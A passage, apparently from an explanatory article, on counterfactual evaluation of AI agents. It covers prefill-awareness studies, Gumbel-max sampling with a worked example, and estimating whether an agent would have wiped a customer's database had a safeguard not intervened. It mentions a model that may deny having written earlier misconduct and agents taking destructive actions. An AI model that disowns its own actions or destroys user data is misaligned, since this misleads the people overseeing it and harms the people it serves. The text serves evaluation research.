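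The defence is weaker if the prefix contains text that the model didn't write. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave models earlier answers or reasoning that researchers had made up, on harmless matters such as whether they preferred indie games to blockbusters. When the made-up text went against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preference, the model identified it as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared. It never identified unaltered text as foreign. It often returned to its usual answer without saying that the made-up text was foreign.

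Drifting back is the bigger worry for an evaluator. If an agent's prefix contains reckless steps that another model took, the agent may disown them and behave well, and the evaluator will underestimate the harm. In 88% of transcripts whose earlier turns described serious misconduct, Opus 4.5 said it hadn't written those turns. Researchers can't easily get Opus 4.5 to produce such transcripts itself, so there is no control group, and some of these denials may reflect a reluctance to admit bad behaviour.

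Reloading a conversation can alter a model's own earlier messages. Wang and colleagues found that their testing software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's earlier messages when it loaded them. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them changed the results substantially. Before a large rerun, an evaluator should check that the text the model receives exactly matches what it received the first time.

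### One conversation or many

All of these reruns estimate rates. An incident investigator may instead want to know whether *this* agent would have wiped *this* customer's database if the safeguard had not intervened. Sampling the agent again gives new runs with new random draws. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these samples from a true counterfactual, which is how a particular text would have turned out with the same random draws.

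The luck enters when the model picks each token. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate piece of software, the sampler, draws one. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a sampler that makes the draws reusable. It gives each token t a random number $u_t$ from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the largest sum:

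$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_t\,\{\log p_t + u_t\}.$$

This picks each token with probability exactly $p_t$. To estimate what would have happened under a different prompt, the researchers compute the model's new probabilities for that prompt and add the *old* random numbers.

Suppose a safeguard adds a warning to the model's input instead of blocking the request. With the warning, the model starts its answer with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time. Without it, the chances are 30% and 70%. In one conversation, the random numbers were 0.50 for "Sorry" and 0.20 for "Sure".

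| Prompt | "Sure" | "Sorry" | First word |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the warning | −0.92 + 0.20 = −0.72 | −0.51 + 0.50 = −0.01 | Sorry |
| Without the warning | −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 | Sure |

The warning changed how the answer started in this conversation, but it wouldn't in every conversation. If the numbers drawn had been −0.50 and 1.00, the answer would have started with "Sorry" with or without the warning. Of all the conversations with the warning that started with "Sorry", half would have started with "Sure" without it. Every conversation that started with "Sure" would still have done so, because removing the warning only made that word more likely. Chatzi and colleagues value this stability because it keeps the new text close to the original wherever the change of prompt gives no reason to depart from it.

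But the answer for a single conversation depends on the sampler. Another common design lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, most probable first, and picks the word where a random number falls. With the warning, "Sorry" covers 0 to 0.6 and "Sure" covers the rest. Without it, "Sure" comes first and covers 0 to 0.7. Every draw below 0.6 changes from "Sorry" to "Sure", so all the conversations that started with "Sorry" would have started with "Sure", rather than half of them as with the previous sampler. Three-quarters of those that started with "Sure" would have switched to "Sorry". The overall rate of "Sure" without the warning is 70% with either sampler.

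Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two mechanisms can produce all the same rates but different results in individual cases, so no amount of data on rates can show which mechanism is right. A company that knows its own sampler can say which mechanism it uses, but an outsider who assumes Gumbel noise can't confirm that assumption from the log.

The company must also have kept the random numbers used to choose each token. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes little memory. Restarting with the same seed is not enough, because a rerun from a longer or shorter prompt can use the random numbers in a different order. If nobody stored the numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues' method can work backwards from the text to random numbers that would have produced it. Many sets of numbers fit, so this gives a range of possible counterfactuals instead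 of one. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered random numbers to show how a student's essay might have read with a different score.

Long texts can eventually diverge even when the draws are reused. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, write a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure island and loses everything. They then changed her name to Maeve and replayed the same draws. The story stayed the same for a few sentences, up to the discovery of the island, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Removing a safeguard from an agent's run is a much bigger change than changing a name, so the replay could diverge from the original almost immediately.

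After that point, reusing the old draws can mislead. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, imagine a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the counterfactual game the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the draws makes the agent more likely to pick "2" again, although its first choice was cautious. Pona and colleagues instead carry over the meaning of the choice, here caution, and prove that averaging their counterfactuals over the random noise gives back the ordinary rate. Somebody still has to decide which aspects of the meaning count. Chance events also occur in the agent's environment, such as a server failure, and *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) adds a separate source of noise for them.

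When an input filter blocks a request, which is the most common intervention, the model never starts writing, so there are no random draws to hold fixed. The investigator can still sample 100 continuations of the same prefix. If 83 of them wipe the database, the agent had roughly an 83% chance of wiping it, assuming the environment is reproduced faithfully. The company's records can't establish whether it would have done so.
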